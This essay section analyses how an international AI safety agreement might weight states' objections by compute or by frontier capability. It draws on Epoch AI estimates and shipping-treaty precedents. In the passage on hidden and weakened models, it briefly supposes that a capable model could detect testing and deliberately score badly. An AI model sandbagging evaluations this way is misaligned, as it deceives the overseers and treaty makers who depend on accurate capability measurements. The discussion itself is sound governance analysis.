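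Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Companies also use it to recommend videos and run smaller systems, for example. A state could therefore gain a large weight from data centres unrelated to the systems that matter most to a safety agreement. Tonnage has a milder version of this fault, since a ferry adds to its flag state's weight even when the parties are amending the rules for oil tankers.

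### Adding up different chips

Governments could not measure computing power by counting chips or data centres, because both vary too much in capacity. China has about 18% of the AI chips in Epoch AI's import data but only about 10% of the compute, because its chips are slower on average. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

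The usual solution is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing processing speeds. This would be a rough counterpart to gross tonnage. But a chip's speed depends on the task. Training a system or answering users' requests also requires fast memory and fast connections between chips, which a measure of peak speed ignores.

The choice of how to measure computing power makes a large difference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's compute grew 2.6-fold by peak speed in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. The difference came mainly from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that these chips made up 50% of the world's peak computing speed but about 73% of its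 capacity for running agents.

Suppose one state owned every Blackwell chip and no others. It would be exactly at the threshold for a veto if computing power were measured by peak speed, and far above it if measured by capacity for running agents. No real state is in that position, but governments choosing a formula would know which chips they had and would presumably argue for the measure that favoured them.

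Electricity is another possible measure, and outsiders can estimate it from a site's cooling equipment and power lines. China's share is about 11% when measured in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031. Weighting by electricity would favour states with inefficient chips, though, because those chips use more electricity for the same work.

Gross tonnage is also an imperfect measure, but governments agreed on it, and they could agree on an imperfect formula for chips. The 1969 tonnage formula still works because a ship's volume means the same thing as it did then. Governments would have to revise a chip formula much more often, because designers keep changing what makes an AI chip useful. Even the newer index can overstate a chip's performance. When Epoch AI checked it with a real AI system, the latest Blackwell chip achieved only about half of the calculated output.

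### Hidden and undeclared chips

A shipowner needs a flag to trade lawfully, so almost every large ship is on some state's register. There is no equivalent register for AI chips, which a company can buy, install and use without any government certifying that they exist.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, which gives buyers a reason to hide them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. Trade statistics also show signs of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

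The figure of 660,000 is about 3% of a world total of 20 million, roughly the share of merchant tonnage that was under sanctions in 2025. Most sanctioned ships are in databases, and analysts can follow many of them at sea, but nobody has a comparable list of smuggled chips.

Estimates that avoid counting chips are even less precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* calculates how many chips China's AI systems need for the work they do. Its estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as ChinaTalk's count of chips, but it assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10%, the low end of the author's range, the estimate would be about 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The author admits that the estimate and the chip count could both be wrong in ways that happen to match.

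Inspecting the largest sites would not be enough. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large data centres, operating or under construction, by July 2026. Their combined capacity equalled about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so most chips were elsewhere. Only three of the sites were in China.

Better technology could help. Researchers at CSET, an American policy institute, have studied ways to verify a chip's location, and some treaty proposals rely on meters built into chips. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), meters reliable enough for a treaty do not exist yet.

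An agreement that limited compute would need some kind of chip register anyway. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. If governments built an inventory that detailed, they could also use it to calculate each state's weight with little extra work.

The same declaration would affect both a government's weight in the objection count and the limits and inspections it faced, so the government would have reasons both to overstate and to understate its chip holdings. The Chinese government would also have to decide whether to claim weight for smuggled chips, since doing so would confirm that they were in China and might expose their suppliers. An AI agreement could discourage exaggeration as IMO does, by basing financial contributions on declared holdings, but other states could check the declarations only if their inspectors could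 enter data centres and see what was inside.

### Weights that are soon out of date

The world's merchant fleet grew about 3.6-fold in the 31 years to 2026. Compute could grow as much in 16 months if it continued at the rate of the year to mid-2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth since 2022 even higher, at about 3.3-fold a year. Growth has slowed somewhat since the surge of 2023. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth in the compute sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

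Suppose an AI agreement used MARPOL's minimum objection period of ten months. If compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, it grows about 2.2-fold in ten months, so around 55% of the compute at the end of the period would have been added during it. Over SOLAS's default period of two years, the share would be 85%. An AI agreement would therefore need a fixed date for counting compute, which the shipping treaties lack for tonnage.

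Fast growth in compute does not change the weights if every country's compute grows at the same rate, and so far the American share has tended to rise. But a state's weight could change quickly if its share of new chips did. With total compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the United States would lose its veto within a year if its share of new chips fell from 78% to less than about 36%. A similar change in where new ships are registered could not take half of the world's tonnage away from one register in a year, although owners could in theory do so by reflagging existing ships.

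Drafters could fix the weights when the agreement was adopted, as the Kyoto Protocol did with emissions, and revise them every few years. But a table of weights even two years old would leave out most of the world's computing power. Updating it every six months would keep it accurate but also reward any government that had been adding computing power quickly.

### Building compute to gain votes

A safety agreement that gave more say to states with more compute might encourage states to acquire it. This would be especially perverse if the agreement were meant to slow the growth of compute. The Montreal Protocol's original count of states' consumption of ozone-depleting substances had a similar flaw.

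Governments already compete for data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a financial model of construction costs, operating costs, taxes and delays to explain how governments can influence where companies build. A government that wanted more weight could offer cheap electricity, low taxes and quick permits, much as open registries compete for ships. A count by location would still be harder to manipulate than tonnage, because a large data centre takes far longer to build than a ship takes to change flag, and its owner can't easily move it afterwards. A count by owner or user would lack this advantage, since companies can set up subsidiaries wherever they like.

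Under the half-share rule, though, almost no government would have a reason to build compute to gain votes. The United States has 72% of the compute and the other states together have 28%, so the others would need to multiply theirs by about 2.6, while the United States added none, before they could block an amendment. A smaller increase would give them no power in the compute count. The incentive would become serious only if the American share fell close to half, when a few large data centres could determine whether the United States kept its veto.

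The United States can also protect its position in a way no flag state can. Liberia cannot stop shipowners from registering in Panama, but the American government can restrict other countries' access to advanced chips, and already does. China makes far too few chips of its own to compensate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips. The United States introduced the controls for other reasons, but if an agreement weighted countries by computing power, every restriction on chip exports would also reduce another government's weight.

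## Frontier capability as the weight, and ways to limit a dominant holder

If governments weighted objections by the capability of each state's AI models instead of its chips, the United States would still dominate. Every model that topped Epoch AI's general ranking between March 2023 and June 2026 came from an American company. Capability is much harder to measure than compute, because a model's score depends on the test and the software built around the model. Whichever measure drafters chose, they would have to decide whether to limit how the largest holder could use its weight.

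### What a capability share could mean

Governments could turn frontier capability, the performance of the most capable AI systems at a given time, into a weight in several ways:

- They could count all the models above a set performance level and give each state its share of them.
- They could give each state a weight based on the score of its best model.
- They could count the companies that have built a model above the level and give each state its share of those developers.

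The case for all of these is that capability indicates danger more directly than hardware does. A model that can help somebody break into a power company's network is dangerous even if it was trained on few chips.

Measuring by compute also overstates the United States' lead over China in capability. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China but leads in capability by only about 6.5 months. The institute calculated that this much extra compute should have produced a lead of about 13 months, and it attributed the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a more capable one.

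This argument for capability may weaken. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers could be using a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would make compute a better guide to who has the most capable models.

### The lead changes companies but not countries

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Half of them held it for about seven weeks or less. When the lead changed, the margin was sometimes small enough to be measurement error.

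Some of these changes were within one company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in 2024, and its GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro followed its o3-pro in 2025. But Anthropic and Google also led at times, so a weight attached to the leading company would have moved repeatedly, while one attached to that company's country would have stayed with the United States throughout.

Counting all models above a minimum score gives China more weight only if that minimum is low enough. In Epoch AI's table, all ten models that score at least 155 are American. A minimum of 150 would include 19 American and five Chinese models, giving the United States 79% of the weight and China 21%. The United States could block an amendment alone in either case.

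A count of models also rewards companies for releasing many versions. Nine of those 24 models are versions of GPT-5 and its successors, so OpenAI alone would have more weight than China.

Counting developers avoids this problem but creates others. The 24 models come from four American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai), so the United States would have 57% of the weight. The best model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, scored 149.73. If it had scored 0.27 points more, each country would have had four developers and half the weight, enough to block any amendment alone.

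Developers' nationality could matter just as much, and it could be disputed, as the nationality of Liberia's tankers was. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as American, but the laboratory's head office is in London. If drafters counted it as British, the United States would have three of the seven developers, or 43%, and would lose its veto.

### No total to hold a share of

Using each state's best score as its weight poses a mathematical problem because the index, unlike tonnage, has no natural zero and its scores don't add up to a meaningful world total. Epoch AI set the scale, which it describes as arbitrary, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It could equally have given them 0 and 20, which would lower every score by 130 without changing the distances between models.

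Suppose an agreement had three members, each represented by one model from the table:

| | United States (GPT-5.5 Pro) | China (Qwen3.7-Max) | France (Mistral Medium 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on Epoch AI's scale | 161.3 | 153.2 | 135.3 |
| Share of the total | 35.9% | 34.1% | 30.1% |
| Score with 130 subtracted | 31.3 | 23.2 | 5.3 |
| Share of the total | 52.3% | 38.8% | 8.9% |

No state can block an amendment alone on the first scale, but the United States can on the second. The models are the same in both cases, so the index gives no reason to prefer either result.

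Epoch AI also recalculates the index as new models and tests arrive, which can slightly change a model's score even when its test results have stayed the same. This does little harm to a research tool, but it could move a model across a treaty's threshold during an objection period.

### One model, two scores

Drafters could use a single test instead of an index, but they would have to specify how to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals an AI system has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

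The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and the other to measure how well a model performs with its own maker's tools.

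Both were record scores. If a treaty had set the threshold at 80%, no model would have qualified with the standard harness, but at least one American model would have qualified with the other harness.

Models other than GPT-6 Astra show a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes it in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. The Strands figure is self-reported and may not come from the same set of games, so the two are not strictly comparable.

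Such scores are also easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

What the test measures also matters, because China would have reason to prefer a test of general helpfulness and the United States a test of hacking. On Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model was only about 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Heffernan. But a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

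### Hidden, weakened and copied models

Developers sometimes delay releasing a model that already works. Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's index needs results from at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a score, so a model that its developer keeps private adds nothing to its country's share. The count could therefore miss the models most relevant to a safety agreement.

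A developer could also make a model look weaker than it is. Reducing the time it spends reasoning may be enough. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 17.5% at a low one. A more capable model might even make itself look weaker, if it could tell it was being tested and had some reason to score badly.

A government might want high or low scores, depending on what else the agreement used them for. If high scores brought inspections and limits on training as well as votes, many governments might prefer low ones. If high scores brought only votes, developers could train their models specifically for the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, already do this more aggressively than other developers.

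Unlike ships, open-weight models can be copied at almost no cost, which raises a further difficulty. At least three of the five Chinese models above 150 have open weights. Suppose 15 governments without a leading AI company each had a local firm modify one of them slightly and submit it as a national model. The number of qualifying models would rise from 24 to 39, and the American share would fall from 79% to 49%. Drafters could exclude copies, but they would have to decide how much a firm must change a model before it counts as new.

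Compute is therefore the better weight, although capability may be closer to what a safety agreement is about. Estimates of chips are uncertain, but they refer to a physical total that inspectors could in principle count.

### Limits on the largest holder

Drafters who kept a compute count could remove the American veto by altering the weights, the threshold or the number of objectors.

The example below uses Epoch AI's estimates of 72% of compute for the United States and 10% for China, and assumes that six other governments hold the rest, with 3% each. Objectors need at least half of the total weight unless the table gives another threshold. The example leaves out the state count. The last column gives the American share of power on the Banzhaf index.

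| Rule | Weights: US, China, each other state | Smallest groups that can block | US power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shares | 72%, 10%, 3% | US alone | 100% |
| Cap of 40% | 40%, 21.4%, 6.4% | US with China or any two others; China with any five others | 61% |
| Cap of 25% | 25%, 25%, 8.3% | US with China; either of them with any three others; all six others | 25% |
| Square roots | 38.5%, 14.3%, 7.9% | Same as with a 40% cap | 61% |
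| Threshold of 80% | 72%, 10%, 3% | US with China or any three others | 56% |
| At least three objectors | 72%, 10%, 3% | US with any two others | 74% |

**Caps.** If drafters cut the American weight from 72 to 40, the total would fall from 100 to 68, and the United States would still hold 59% of it. To limit the United States to 40% of the total, they would have to cut its weight to about 18.7, because the other states' combined weight of 28 must make up the remaining 60%.

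A 40% cap reduces the United States' weight more than its power to block amendments. Of the 128 groups of states that could block an amendment, 121 include the United States. The other seven each consist of China and at least five of the six smaller states.

A 25% cap is much stricter. Reducing the American weight that far raises China's share above 25% too, so the cap applies to both. They end up with equal weights, although the United States has seven times as much compute. The weights then barely reflect compute, even though they were meant to.

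Taking the square root of each state's compute reduces large differences but keeps the states in the same order. The square root of 72 is about 8.5 and that of 3 is about 1.7, so the United States would have about five times the weight of a small holder instead of 24 times. In this example, the blocking groups are the same as under the 40% cap.

Square-root weights come from voting theory. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed weighting each state's vote by the square root of its population, so that citizens of large and small countries would have roughly equal influence. His argument depends on counting people who vote, so it does not carry over to chips.

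The formula also makes the American weight depend on how the other states divide their compute. If 18 states had 1% each, instead of six with 3%, the American weight would fall from 38.5% to 28.6%, even though the American share of compute would be the same. Groups of states would have more weight if they joined separately. A bloc with 9% of the compute has a weight of 3 as one party, but three parties with 3% each have a combined weight of 5.2.

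**A higher threshold**, requiring objectors to hold 80% of compute, would mean the United States needed China or three of the smaller states to block an amendment. (At the IMF, by contrast, a higher threshold makes blocking easier.) But the other governments have only 28% between them, so they still could not block one without the United States.

The protection would also disappear if the American share rose to 80%. This is plausible because the American share of new compute was already close to that in early 2026. Under square-root weighting, the United States would need a share of about 87% to regain its veto, if the other states kept their relative sizes, and under a 40% cap it could not regain its veto at any share.

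An agreement could require a minimum number of objecting states. If the minimum were three, the United States would need two partners, and China's objection would count no more toward that minimum than the smallest holder's. In a treaty with more than a hundred parties, this would hardly restrain the United States. Support for IMO's Net-Zero Framework weakened in 2025 amid American tariff threats, and finding two governments willing to object would be far easier than eroding support for a measure like that.

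**Weights from a past year.** Basing the weights on an earlier year would stop governments from building data centres to gain votes, but it would not remove the American veto, judging by the yearly shares Banyan Hill reports. Old weights would also keep the United States dominant in the treaty even if it later lost that dominance in practice, much as Russia kept its 1990 weight under Kyoto.

An AI agreement could adapt the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities, so that an amendment would fail if more than half of the AI-producing states or more than half of the other parties objected. With eight producers and 100 other parties, any five producers could block an amendment, and an objection from the United States would count no more than one from the smallest producer.

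The separate count for the other states would add nothing if the agreement also copied MARPOL's state count, because 36 objections would then be enough, while the separate majority would need 51. The producers' count would depend on which states qualified as producers. If a state needed a model scoring at least 150 on Epoch AI's index, only the United States and China would qualify, and both would have to object. If the minimum were 155, only the United States would qualify, and it would regain its veto.

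Most of these limits would work the same way for capability shares, unless one state held all the weight. With a bar of 155, every other state would have zero weight, and neither a cap nor square roots could change that.

### Would the United States still join?

Most of these limits take away the United States' power to defeat an amendment alone. Washington would mind this less if a state that objects to an amendment stays exempt from it, as under SOLAS and MARPOL, because the United States would then lose only the power to stop other states from applying the rule among themselves.

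The United States already belongs to MARPOL on those terms, although its register is far too small to give it a veto. But this is weak evidence about AI, because few ships fly the American flag and American companies have far more to lose from foreign rules on AI than from rules on ships. The United States has kept its veto at the IMF, where it has contributed more money than any other member.

The United States would probably find the 80% threshold and the three-objector rule easiest to accept, because nobody could use the compute count without its support. For the same reason, other governments would gain little from either. China would find a 25% cap much more attractive, but the United States could fairly object to equality with a state that has a seventh of its compute.

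A 40% cap looks like the most defensible compromise. It leaves the United States in almost every blocking group, gives China's objection some value, and keeps working if the American share grows. Those are the only reasons for choosing 40%, and governments would have to bargain over the figure. If the United States refused to join without a veto, none of the designs that remove the veto would help.

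### People in states without an AI industry

Every version of the weights faces a more basic objection. Safety rules exist largely to protect people who don't build AI, and most of those people live in states with few chips and no leading developer. A count based on production gives the most power to the governments whose companies would pay for a rule, and almost none to these states, whose citizens would be harmed without it.

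Software security is an example. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Companies can fix the flaws that are found, so the disclosures may well have made people safer. But attackers can use the same ability, and hospitals and banks in countries without an AI company run much of the same software. Those countries' governments have an interest in who can use such a model and when, which a compute count would not reflect.

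Coastal states can make a similar complaint about tonnage, but shipping has no agreed measure of who is exposed to harm. If advanced AI could harm people anywhere, population would be a reasonable measure of exposure, and it is easy to count. India and China would together hold about 35% of the weight and the United States about 4%, so no state could block an amendment alone.

The main reply is that an agreement protects nobody unless it covers the developers. On this view, other governments accept extra weight for the main AI states in order to bring them in, and their own citizens gain as a result. States without an AI industry would also keep the objection threshold based on the number of states but, like coastal states in shipping, they would more often need to pass a rule than to stop one.

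The point about reaching developers is stronger, but it supports a veto only if the main AI states would refuse to join without one. If they would join anyway, the exemption for objectors already protects them, and a veto would mainly let them stop other countries from agreeing on rules for their own markets.
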